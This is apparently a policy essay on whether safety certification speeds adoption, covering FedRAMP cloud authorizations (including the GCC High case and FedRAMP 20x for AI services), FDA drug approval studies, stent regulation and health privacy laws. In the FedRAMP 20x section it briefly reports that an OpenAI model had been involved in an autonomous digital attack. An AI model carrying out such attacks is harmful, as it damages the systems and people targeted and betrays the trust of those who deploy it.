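These figures suggest that reusing assessments works. In April 2023 there were about five agency authorizations for every authorized service, so agencies often relied on one that someone else had sponsored. But growth slowed from about 21 new authorizations a month between 2017 and 2019 to about 12 a month over the next four years.

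In the 2019 review, 15 of the 24 agencies also reported using unauthorized services. One used 90 and the other 14 used a total of 157. Some said that no authorized provider met their needs, and one had issued its own approval while the provider was still going through the FedRAMP process. GAO also blamed OMB for not checking whether agencies followed the rule. In late 2022, nine agencies still reported using unauthorized services, among them GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The drop from 15 to nine may be real, but the earlier figure came from GAO's survey and the later one from agencies' reports to OMB, which had not made sure that those reports were complete.

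### Would agencies have moved to the cloud anyway?

Some of the growth would probably have happened without FedRAMP. A year before the programme began, OMB had told agencies to move to cloud services where feasible, and private companies outside FedRAMP's reach were moving to the cloud in the same years. The number of authorizations also counts paperwork rather than use. Agencies sent in their letters voluntarily, and an agency that had used a service for years added one to the total when its letter arrived.

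Popular services also tended to gain authorization first. The joint board considered how widely agencies already used each service when it chose which applicants to take on. Large providers could afford the process more easily, and providers that already worked with an agency had an obvious place to seek a sponsor. Authorized services would therefore have more users than unauthorized ones even if authorization had no effect on demand.

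FedRAMP itself created part of the barrier that an authorization removes. Four providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, and some described agencies that wanted to use their service but did not want to pay for sponsoring it. Without the authorization requirement, some of these agencies would presumably have bought the service. The widespread use of unauthorized services also suggests that agencies were willing to adopt the technology without an authorization.

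Whether FedRAMP sped up adoption depends on what it is compared with. Adoption would probably have been slower and more expensive if every agency had continued to run its own full review, as federal law might well have required, and faster but less safe if agencies had been free to buy whatever they liked. Supporters of certification tend to have the first alternative in mind and critics the second. Neither comparison is very informative about buyers in a market with no such rule.

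Reassurance did play some part. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2026 that some Justice Department officials were nervous about who might gain access to court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department's specialists recommended a Microsoft service that they believed could meet its stricter security needs. A trustworthy assessment might persuade such a buyer to move to the cloud when it otherwise would not.

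GAO's reviews did not try to estimate how much cloud computing agencies would have used without FedRAMP. Researchers could do so by comparing agencies' total cloud use before and after a service gained authorization, in cases where the timing was unrelated to demand. The backlog that FedRAMP cleared in 2025 might provide such cases, since some services may have gained authorization sooner only because the queue was shorter.

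### A service too widely used to reject

The Justice Department chose Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The department approved it in early 2020, after an outside firm hired by Microsoft had assessed it. The Marketplace then listed it as "in process", and FedRAMP's staff began their own review that April.

ProPublica based its account on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, starting with email. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details, and later versions of the diagrams did not satisfy the reviewers either. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft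 it would have to start again.

Meanwhile, the service had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors, because agencies could use it during the review and took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. The department pressed FedRAMP to authorize the service. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because a refusal would have disrupted the agencies that already used it.

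Microsoft said that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it had since met the conditions of its authorization. It also said it had never received the team's critical findings. A former reviewer said two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA did not respond to questions about GCC High but said it had since strengthened FedRAMP's oversight.

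The reviewers found problems with how Microsoft looked for and repaired vulnerabilities in GCC High, but their main complaint was that they had too little information to judge its security. The case therefore does not show that the product was unsafe. It does show that reusing assessments can spread a weak one as easily as a sound one. Wide adoption also led to the authorization, which is the reverse of the usual explanation. A certifier that lets customers use a product during a long review may find that it can no longer refuse to approve it.

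The assessment firms have a conflict of interest like TRUSTe's, since the company under assessment chooses and pays them. GSA told ProPublica that this creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. FedRAMP's staff provide a second check that TRUSTe's customers never had, and in this case they noticed the problem but could not act on it in time.

### Allegations of invented audits

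SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have no such second check, which makes the allegations against Delve more worrying. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies gather evidence for security audits. *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service* (2026), a post by the anonymous DeepDelver, accused it of inventing much of that evidence. The American Bazaar quoted the post as describing "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". The post also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks.

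Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports, and that an analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports. It also reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages covering several standards. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it has a reason to highlight a competitor's troubles. Delve has denied the allegations. The firms that signed the reports are also under suspicion, since a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion and Delve is not an auditor.

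If the allegations are true, many buyers relied on reports that contained almost no information. The reports would still have let sellers into new markets, because procurement offices that ask for a SOC 2 report often check only that the seller has one. In *SOC 2 Is Broken* (2026), Chio, who runs a company called Coverbase, argues that the case exposes a gap between what a report states and what happens inside the seller's business. The seller pays for the report and wants it quickly and cheaply, while the buyer needs it to be accurate but usually has no say in choosing the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be legally liable.

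A trust seal had to impress shoppers to raise online sales, but a security certificate that meets a purchasing requirement keeps raising sales until the requirement changes. Higher sales are therefore even weaker evidence that a safeguard is credible in cloud computing than in online shopping.

### The faster route and AI services

FedRAMP has tried to remove some of the delay and cost. In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a route that replaces much of the written description of a service's security with measurable results, known as Key Security Indicators. A provider on this route doesn't need an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP reports that it authorized an initial 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot by September 2025, and an initial eight of 14 in a second pilot, at the moderate level, by March 2026. In the year to September 2025 FedRAMP granted a record 144 authorizations, most by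 the older route.

AI services received priority in August 2025. To qualify, a service had to offer a conversational AI system for routine use by federal workers, keep customers' data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months, according to FedRAMP (2025). It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, was first on the priority list. These rules favoured products that agencies already wanted, so their later use cannot show how much the faster route contributed to their adoption.

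The full version of 20x is still very new. FedRAMP published its consolidated rules in June 2026, after renaming its authorizations "certifications" and replacing the impact levels with classes from A to D. Providers could apply for the two middle classes from 31 August (Coalfire, *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open*, 2026). Two months later the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification, roughly equivalent to the old moderate level, which allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its product (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government already had certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

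Certification lets agencies adopt new AI models quickly. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP certifies the security of the cloud service, and a model can change a great deal while the service stays the same.

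Nobody has shown how much 20x has increased agencies' use of AI. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that products from the pilots had "already seen wide-scale usage across government" but admitted that it lacked the data to demonstrate this. Outsiders cannot easily check, because in July FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing figures on the reuse of authorizations. Other changes at about the same time could also have increased use. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to agencies for $1, and GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main purchasing schedule, FedScoop reported. The White House was also pressing agencies to adopt AI. Agencies could already use Anthropic's models through Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms, so some of the use that FedRAMP reports may have moved from those platforms to newly certified products.

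Speed may also have reduced the value of the certificate. ProPublica found that staff cuts in 2025 had left FedRAMP with about two dozen employees, and that its $10 million budget was its lowest in a decade. Former staff and others who had worked with the programme feared that it had become a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risks, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the staff to make that judgement, and FedRAMP was created partly to spare them the work.

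## Approval before sale: medicines

American law forbids companies to sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Unapproved drugs have almost no legal sales, so researchers cannot compare a new drug's sales before and after approval. They can make that comparison when a drug already on the market gains approval for a second disease, because American doctors could already prescribe it for that disease. In those cases, approval raises use. But approval also costs so much that companies abandon some drugs and never start on others, which counts against the claim that safeguards speed up adoption.

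### What the FDA requires

A company first tests a possible drug on animals and then usually runs three phases of human trials (Dubois, Gentry and Tunçel, *Strategic Submissions*, 2026). Phase I gives the drug to a small group to find common side effects and learn how the body processes it. Phase II compares it with a placebo or another drug in a larger group to see whether it works. Phase III, the largest and usually the most expensive, tests it on several hundred to several thousand patients to collect more evidence on safety, effectiveness, dosage and interactions with other drugs. The company applies for approval only after these trials. According to *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety*, a briefing from the American technology think tank ITIF, discovery and animal testing can take up to six years, human trials up to nine, and the FDA's review more than one.

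Until 1962, companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA could block a drug only if the company had failed to show it was safe, and had at most 180 days to do so. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) describes how the law changed. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on complaints that companies were selling minor variants of old drugs at high prices, with exaggerated claims. His reforms might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, and the news alarmed the public.

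The 1962 amendments required proof of efficacy, meaning evidence that a drug does what its maker claims. They also removed the time limit on the FDA's review, put clinical trials under its supervision, and let companies advertise only the effects that the FDA had accepted.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, known as an indication. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may also prescribe it for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing. Dubois and colleagues cite research on 160 common drugs in which off-label prescriptions made up about 21% of use. In that research, strong scientific evidence supported only 27% of the off-label uses. Off-label prescribing is especially common in cancer care. The economist Tabarrok (2000) cites a government study in which 56% of cancer patients had received a drug off-label.

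### A second use as a natural experiment

A drug's first approval allows the company to sell it and also shows doctors that the FDA found the evidence convincing. When the FDA approves a second use, the drug is already on sale, so any resulting rise in prescriptions must come from something other than permission to sell. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026), in *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, used approvals of additional uses to measure the effect of approval on demand. They found that approval raised a drug's use in the newly approved disease by 25% within a year. The increase was larger where the off-label market had been small. Later approvals in the same disease added less.

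The cancer drug Keytruda shows how the comparison works. The FDA approved it for melanoma, a skin cancer, in September 2014. It approved the drug for the most common type of lung cancer in October 2015, for patients whose disease had progressed despite chemotherapy, and in May 2017 as part of a first treatment. Doctors could legally prescribe Keytruda for lung cancer from 2014. If approval itself matters, lung cancer prescriptions should jump in late 2015 and rise less, if at all, in 2017, when doctors learned less from the approval.

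Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite explain the method in detail in an earlier draft, *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size* (2021). They read several thousand drug labels and FDA letters and found 1,552 approved uses of 784 drugs between 1995 and 2019, of which 619 came after the drug's original approval. Using a large American health insurer's records, they inferred why each new patient was taking a drug from the illnesses doctors had recorded in the previous 180 days. They followed each drug from ten quarters before a new approval to six quarters after it.

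The draft's main sample contained 136 approvals of existing drugs for additional diseases. Just before approval, an average of 9.6% of the drug's new patients had that disease. By the quarter after approval, this share had risen by 4.1 percentage points, or 43%. The published estimate is much lower, at 25%. Either increase is large compared with the effect of what doctors learned without the FDA's help. In the draft, the share was flat for two and a half years before approval and did not keep growing after the initial rise. Even at the fastest pre-approval growth rate consistent with the data, off-label use would have taken about four and a half years to grow as much as the share did in the two quarters around approval.

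The draft measured the share of each drug's new patients who had the newly approved disease, and a change in that share doesn't establish how many more people took the drug. Suppose that 100 people start a drug each quarter and the share rises from 9.6% to 13.7%. If the number of other patients stays the same, the number with the disease grows by nearly half. If the total stays at 100 instead, the drug has gained some patients with that disease and lost others. For cancer drugs, the share fell back to its old level within six quarters. Berger and colleagues suggest that growth in the drugs' other uses may have caused this, in which case the number of patients with the newly approved disease need not have fallen.

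### Why doctors prescribe more after approval

Approval could raise use by making insurers more willing to pay. Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's permission before it will cover a drug, and they have less room to refuse an approved use. If this explained the result, drugs that usually need prior authorization would gain more from approval. In the draft, their gain was only 0.5 percentage points larger. But this test covered 30 approvals, and the margin of error ran from 3.8 points smaller to 4.8 points larger, so it could not rule out a substantial role for insurers. The published article still concludes that approval works by increasing demand, not by easing insurers' restrictions.

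Doctors might also be responding to the clinical trials rather than to FDA approval. Berger and colleagues looked at 48 approvals for which they knew when the company had publicly registered the main trial. The rise after registration was 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, compared with 5.1 points after approval. But registering a trial shows only that a company thinks a drug is promising, and doctors probably care more about the results. The researchers had no systematic record of when results came out. The flat trend before approval is somewhat reassuring, because companies often announce results before the FDA decides, and any large response should have appeared then.

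The gain was larger when doctors had more to learn. When the new disease was medically unlike those for which a drug already had approval, the share rose by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for a closely related disease. A new approval within the same disease, such as for an earlier stage of a cancer, made no detectable difference. This fits the buying rule from the first section, that a certificate matters most to a buyer in doubt. A lung specialist, for example, may know little about a drug that skin cancer specialists have used for a year.

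Approval also lets a company promote the new use to doctors, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of promotion from that of the FDA's endorsement. Berger and colleagues argue that marketing does not fully explain the jump, because the jump is larger than earlier research on drug advertising would predict and comes almost at once. But companies' choices suggest that the right to advertise matters to them. In December 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that truthful off-label promotion was protected speech. Dubois and colleagues compared first uses with later ones among drugs that had reached Phase III, and found that later uses became less likely to gain approval after the ruling. Some companies apparently saw less reason to pay for approval once they could promote a use without it.

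Approval may also draw patients away from other treatments, which economists call business stealing. A patient who starts Keytruda after its approval for lung cancer might otherwise have received chemotherapy or a competing drug. The draft's data show how each drug's patients divide among diseases, but not how many people with lung cancer get any drug treatment. "Market expansion" in the article's title refers to the market for the approved drug. A 25% gain for that drug is therefore an upper limit on the extra treatment that approval causes, unless approval also increases the use of competing drugs.

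### What disappeared after 1962

Peltzman, writing half a century earlier, saw a very different effect from the same law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose chemical formula nobody had sold before) a year in the twelve years before the amendments, and 16.1 a year in the eight years after.

| Peltzman's measures | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
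| New chemical entities a year (1951–62, 1963–70) | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Other new drugs a year, mostly combinations (same periods) | 297.9 | 94.4 |
| American new chemical entities for each British one (1960–61, 1966–71) | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Important new drugs' share of all prescriptions after one year (1960–62, 1964–69) | 1.58% | 0.57% |
| Share rated effective in the American Medical Association's reviews (1960–62, 1964–70) | 80% | 90% |

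To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model in which companies develop new drugs as the market for medicines grows. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, and it forecast 41 new drugs a year for the years that followed, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments. The model was based on only 15 yearly observations, but the comparison with Britain, which had no such law, also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs.

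Fewer new drugs could still mean more drug use if each one sold better. Peltzman closely anticipated the modern claim in a footnote. If buyers badly wanted independent evaluation and no private firm could profitably supply it, he wrote, government testing might raise demand by more than it raised costs, and the number of new drugs would rise. His figures gave no sign of this. New drugs' share of prescriptions fell about as much as their number, so each one sold roughly as much as before.

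That result depends on leaving out two important groups of drugs, diuretics and oral contraceptives. With them included, the new drugs' share of prescriptions falls only from 1.77% to 1.18%, and use per new drug rises by roughly 70%. Peltzman excluded them because companies had essentially invented both groups just before 1960, so he saw their later success as a product of the old system. Even with them included, total use of new drugs fell by a third.

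Peltzman also looked for signs that the missing drugs would have been bad ones. If exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have abandoned many new drugs after trying them. Instead, new drugs from 1960–62 held about 8.3% of their markets one year after launch and the same share after four years. The market share of the 16 drugs that the American Medical Association's reviews rated poorly did fall, by about 13% a year. Peltzman concluded that useless drugs already lost sales without the law, and that the law worked much like an arbitrary quota. He estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

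The last row of the table, the best evidence against Peltzman, shows that the share of drugs reviewers rated effective rose from 64 out of 80 to 85 out of 94. He considered the increase too uncertain to accept, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time. He also counted generously when deciding which drugs were doubtful. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that a new drug became half as likely to be a poor choice.

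### Replies to Peltzman

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) replied to Peltzman in the same journal that, without an outside check, doctors and patients may be too suspicious of new drugs rather than too trusting. Peltzman had looked mainly for the money people wasted on drugs they overrated. If people underrated good drugs, certification would have a benefit that his calculation largely missed. Berger and colleagues cite this argument, and their own results support it, because doctors prescribed drugs more once the FDA had confirmed a use that was already available to them.

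Peltzman had considered a version of the objection. If bad drugs had made doctors cautious about all new drugs before 1962, sales of good drugs should have risen as sales of bad ones fell, and sales of individual drugs should have become steadier after the law. Relative to the size of their markets, sales did not become steadier. This evidence is indirect and comes from a small number of drugs.

Berger and colleagues also argue that Peltzman studied too short a period. If approval makes successful drugs more profitable, companies should eventually invest more in new drugs, but these take many years to develop. His data end in 1970, eight years after the law passed. A recovery might have come later, but it would have had to be very large to reverse a fall of more than 60%.

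Peltzman also left the law's effect on dangerous drugs out of this paper and dealt with it elsewhere. A drug that injures its users can reduce the use of other drugs too, so the paper is an incomplete test of the claim about adoption as well as an incomplete measure of the law's value. The dispute was never settled. A 1977 essay on drug regulation, hosted by the Cato Institute, describes researchers' attempts to find out whether the FDA was too strict and "their exceedingly chilly reception by the policy community."

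Critics of the FDA also point to off-label prescribing. Tabarrok, like Peltzman, doubts that patients need proof of efficacy before a drug goes on sale, and notes that doctors manage without it whenever they prescribe off-label. Research in France gives this view some support. A study by Tunçel, cited in a later paper by Dubois, Tunçel and colleagues, found that off-label drugs for depression worked no worse than approved ones, and estimated that banning off-label use would raise spending on prescription drugs by 15% without improving health. Berger and colleagues, however, found that off-label use did not spread over time as it would have if doctors were steadily learning which uses worked.

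### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

Europe and the United States regulate medical devices differently, so economists can compare two approval systems operating at the same time. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, usually from a large randomised trial. In Europe, a company chose one of more than 70 private organisations, known as notified bodies, to certify that its stent was safe and performed as intended. Smaller and cheaper trials were usually enough.

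Grennan and Town had monthly data from 2004 to 2013 on 372 American hospitals and 416 European ones. In a typical month, 11 stents were on the market in the United States and 39 in Europe. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached American patients, and the rest arrived an average of ten months later than in Europe. But American doctors had much better evidence. About 86% of the stents on sale in the United States had a published trial before they went on the market, compared with 20% in Europe. The typical American stent had been tested in trials on 1,313 patients, against 280 in Europe.

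The most informative comparison is within Europe, between stents that were also undergoing American trials and stents that were not. When they went on sale in Europe, the quality of both groups was about equally uncertain, although the stents in American trials were better on average. As the trials went on, European doctors used those stents more, and their use fluctuated less from month to month. Stents outside the trials showed neither change. European doctors seem to have been learning from evidence that American law had forced companies to produce. They learned almost nothing from using the devices themselves, because nobody systematically linked the choice of stent to patients' outcomes.

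Grennan and Town then used a model to estimate how much testing would give patients and manufacturers the greatest total benefit. European trials would have had to run at least 16 or 17 months longer, which would have raised the total benefit by 3 to 7%. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model. If the FDA had required no more testing than European regulators did, Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off, because they would have lost the evidence from American trials.

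The most relevant estimate for adoption is that the market for stents would shrink significantly without any testing. This supports the strict form of the claim that safety requirements speed up adoption, but it is also the estimate furthest from the data, because both regions in the study required basic safety tests throughout the period. The results also come from improved versions of a device that doctors already knew well, and the model does not count inventions that companies never began because of the cost of trials.

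### Where gains and losses cancel out

Approval has two effects on total use that pull in opposite directions. It removes some products and raises the use of those that remain. If the products are equally valuable, total use rises only when

(1 − share of products lost) × (1 + gain in use per product) > 1.

With the published gain of 25%, approval breaks even if it eliminates 20% of products, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The draft's 43% would have allowed it to eliminate 30%. The required gain grows quickly as more products disappear:

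| Share of products lost | Gain in use per remaining product needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 61% (Peltzman's fall in new chemical entities) | 158% |
| 81% (European stents that never reached the United States) | about 420% |

On these figures, the 1962 law greatly reduced the use of new drugs, because a gain of 25% is far short of 158%. But the formula treats every lost product as an average one, and there are good reasons to think many would have been less widely used. Regulators reject some drugs because they do not work. Companies drop others because they expect too few sales to cover the cost of trials. Patients who would have used a missing product can often take something similar instead.

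The 81% of European stents that never reached the United States accounted for only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Making up for a 23% loss of use takes a gain of 30%, compared with 420% if every type of stent counted equally. A patient with a blocked artery who cannot have one stent will also normally receive another. If three-quarters of those patients did, the loss would fall to about 6% of use, and a gain of just over 6% would make up for it.

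A drug missing from the market might have been the only treatment for a rare disease. Its few potential users would then have no substitute, and figures for total use would barely reflect their loss. It could also have become the most popular drug of its generation. Peltzman found that the drugs lost after 1962 were probably no worse than those that survived, which is why his estimate of the cost is so high.

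The 25% gain may not reflect what approval does for the average drug. Companies decide which uses to submit to the FDA, and presumably choose those where they expect approval to help most. Gupta and Kao (2024) found signs that companies look for the most lenient route to a first approval, often in a smaller disease, and then rely on wider use. Remicade, for example, was first approved for Crohn's disease and later became a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis and several other autoimmune diseases. If companies skip approval where doctors are already willing to prescribe a drug, the gain for a typical use is smaller than 25%. But the gain from a first approval might be much larger, because a drug that had never passed the FDA's safety checks would face more suspicion.

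Requiring approval also reduces a drug's use by delaying its sale. If a drug would otherwise have been used for ten years, a one-year delay loses a tenth of that use, the same loss as if one such drug in ten had never appeared. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme gives companies early guidance from senior officials when a drug for a serious condition looks promising. ITIF reports that the programme cut late-stage development time by 23%. Drugs that went through it were as safe after approval as similar drugs that did not. Better-designed approval can therefore reduce lost use while keeping the evidence that increases adoption.

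### Confidence in medicines as a whole

The drug and stent studies both measure what happens to a single product when evidence about it appears. Neither could detect the broader effect Carpenter and colleagues proposed, in which approval raises confidence in medicines generally. That would support even old drugs and off-label prescribing.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), an earlier draft of Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff's article, sets out the mathematics. In the model, everyone has only an estimate of a product's true quality. Suppose a company's product succeeds in four of ten tests, an estimate of 0.40, and the regulator requires at least 0.41. One more success would raise the estimate to five out of eleven, or 0.45, and the product would pass. A weaker product with three successes in ten would need two more in a row, for five out of twelve, or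 0.42. Without the regulator, the company would sell the product immediately, because more tests would cost money without increasing sales.

The disagreement over standards therefore forces companies to produce evidence they otherwise would not, which leaves buyers less uncertain about quality. In the model, this is enough to make people use more of the products and switch more readily to better ones, even if approval hardly improves average quality and even if buyers don't mind risk. Carpenter and colleagues state that they leave out some of the costs of approval, so their result cannot show that a country should have an FDA. The model also has only one company dealing with the regulator, so it is little help in estimating how many products approval drives away.

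The court ruling on off-label promotion gives some support to the first half of this argument. When companies could promote a use without formal approval, they sought fewer approvals and so had less reason to run large trials.

The second half of the argument, that approval raises confidence in medicines in general, is much harder to test. All developed countries require approval before a first sale, so researchers have no modern market without it for comparison. That confidence would also affect every drug at once, leaving no unaffected group within a country. The years around 1962 are a poor substitute because the FDA had been checking drugs for safety since 1938. In the stent study, European doctors gained confidence in the particular stents that were in American trials, with no sign of it spreading to the rest. This fits doctors learning about individual products better than it fits them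 trusting the whole class more. But every stent in the study had already passed a basic European check, so the general confidence may already have been there.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

In September 2020, nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines publicly promised not to seek approval until they had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. There were fears at the time that political pressure would lead the FDA to accept weaker evidence. Berger and colleagues treat the promise as a sign that the companies valued a strict review, since a lax one would have been quicker and cheaper. The promise is weaker evidence of this than a company's spending would be, because the companies gave up little by making it and also had their reputations to protect if something went wrong.

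*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that applies Peltzman's approach to recent policy, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A regulator can shorten the approval process considerably and still keep the large trials that confidence depends on, as the FDA did with these vaccines.

The FDA's full approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine looks like a chance to measure the effect of its endorsement. Americans began receiving the vaccine in December 2020 under an emergency authorization, and the FDA fully approved it on 23 August 2021. The vaccine did not change, so a jump in uptake would have to come from approval, much as it does when a drug is approved for a second use. First doses had been rising since July, as the Delta variant spread, and they fell back during September, which does not look like a large and lasting gain in confidence.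 But most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one, and those who remained were probably the hardest to reassure.

FDA approval also made it easier to require vaccination. Within days the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to be vaccinated, and many employers and universities introduced their own mandates. Uptake that autumn therefore reflected these mandates and the Delta wave as well as any confidence that approval gave people, and national totals cannot separate these effects.

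## Privacy laws as a test of the trust argument

A trust seal or security certificate can help one seller win customers from others, but a law that binds every seller gives none of them that advantage. If total use grows faster where such a law applies, the extra use is probably market expansion. Privacy laws are a good place to look for this effect because American states have passed different laws at different times, which lets researchers compare the results, and because many people worry about their data, so a law has real doubts to remove.

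### Electronic records in hospitals

Electronic medical record systems let hospitals store patients' information on computers and send it to other hospitals. Some American states limit when hospitals can disclose this information to outsiders without the patient's permission. These laws might encourage hospitals to buy the systems, because patients would object less, or discourage them from doing so, because the records would be harder to share. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that the laws reduced adoption by more than 24%.

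Miller and Tucker's 2008 working paper explains how they reached this figure. They matched data on software purchases at 2,910 hospitals with surveys of state law. A simple comparison favoured the trust argument, since hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records. But those states might also have had wealthier or better-organised patients who wanted both privacy and modern hospitals. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for factors that made a state more likely to have a privacy law but were otherwise unrelated to hospital software. They used the share of residents who had joined the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketing, and the state's resistance to federal rules on identity cards. When they counted only the differences in law that these measures could explain, the effect of privacy laws on adoption became negative.

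They attribute the effect to lost network benefits, since a system is worth more to a hospital when its neighbours have one too. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that another nearby would adopt by about 7%. In states with a law, they detected no such increase. Hospitals there were also less likely to choose software that worked easily with their neighbours' systems.

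The method assumes that people's taste for privacy affects hospitals' adoption only through the law. But people who dislike telemarketers may also dislike electronic records, so hospitals might have hesitated even without a law. Miller and Tucker checked their method on computers that monitor patients in intensive care and found no significant effect. Those computers rarely send data outside the hospital, though, so they would not provoke the same objections. The main estimate in the working paper was also imprecise, and a result that large could arise by chance up to one time in ten. The study is fairly good evidence that the laws did not speed up adoption, but weaker evidence that they cut it by as much as a quarter.

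### Consent rules with money attached

A health information exchange is a network through which separate hospitals and clinics share patients' records. In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) compared states that had passed different laws about these exchanges. Some offered incentives, usually funding, some set privacy rules, and some did both. The researchers checked every six months from 2004 to 2009 whether each local healthcare market had an exchange, either planned or working. Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, summarises the results for Carnegie Mellon University:

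| State law | Effect on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives and a patient consent requirement | 11% net increase in the likelihood of a working exchange |
| Incentives without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer exchanges |

This is some of the best evidence for the trust argument, because incentives alone had no measurable effect. Exchanges in states that combined incentives with consent also reported less trouble over patients' privacy concerns, which suggests that the consent rule removed an obstacle that money could not. But states chose their own laws, and a legislature that dealt with both funding and consent may have been more determined to have an exchange. Working exchanges were also rare at the time. A 2006 survey that Miller and Tucker cite found only 26 fully operational ones nationwide.

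### How both results can be true

In both studies, privacy rules on their own were associated with less adoption. Adoption was higher only where a state also provided funding, presumably because public money covered the cost of collecting consent. The technologies also differ, since a hospital can use electronic records internally without sharing them, but an exchange exists only to share data, so worried patients are a much bigger threat to it.

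Clearer law may also have helped. Apathy and Holmgren note in *Opt-in consent policies* that organisations often act as cautiously as possible when no consent law specifies what they may share. A rule written for exchanges can specify this, whereas the confidentiality laws in the hospital study mostly added a restriction.

The studies also count different things. Adjerid and colleagues counted exchanges, which can operate with very few patients. Apathy and Holmgren cite research in which more than 95% of patients took part when the exchange included them unless they objected (opt-out), but only 19% did when they had to agree first (opt-in). At those rates, an opt-in state would need five times as many exchanges as an opt-out state to connect the same number of patients, if each exchange served a population of the same size.

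Japan's government has funded more than 400 health information exchanges since the 2000s, but only about 1% of the population has registered, according to *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* (2025). In *Health Care Worker Usage of Large-Scale Health Information Exchanges in Japan* (2024), six exchanges that relied on paper consent forms had enrolled between 1.9% and 21.2% of local people. A seventh, which added some patients automatically unless they opted out, had enrolled 69.5%. Consent rules may therefore help exchanges open while keeping most patients out of them.

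Apathy and Holmgren did not find that opt-in rules reduced the volume of sharing in American hospitals in 2016, but they could measure volume only at hospitals that had already met a federal standard for using digital records. They found that hospitals in opt-in states were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those in opt-out states to say that complex privacy rules made it hard to know what they could share. Even if a consent law is clearer than no law, it may still leave many hospitals unsure what they can share.

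### Control over genetic data

Miller and Tucker later studied genetic tests for cancer risk, which gave patients more reason to worry because an insurer or employer might use the results against them. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) compared three kinds of state privacy law using national health surveys from 2000, 2005 and 2010, with 81,543 respondents. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing* reports the size of the effects. On average, 0.54% of people had taken a test.

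- Laws that gave patients control over later disclosure of their data raised testing by 83%, which would take the average rate to about 1%.
- Laws that required informed consent, without giving patients further control, cut it by 69%, to about 0.17%.
- Laws against genetic discrimination by insurers or employers had no detectable effect.

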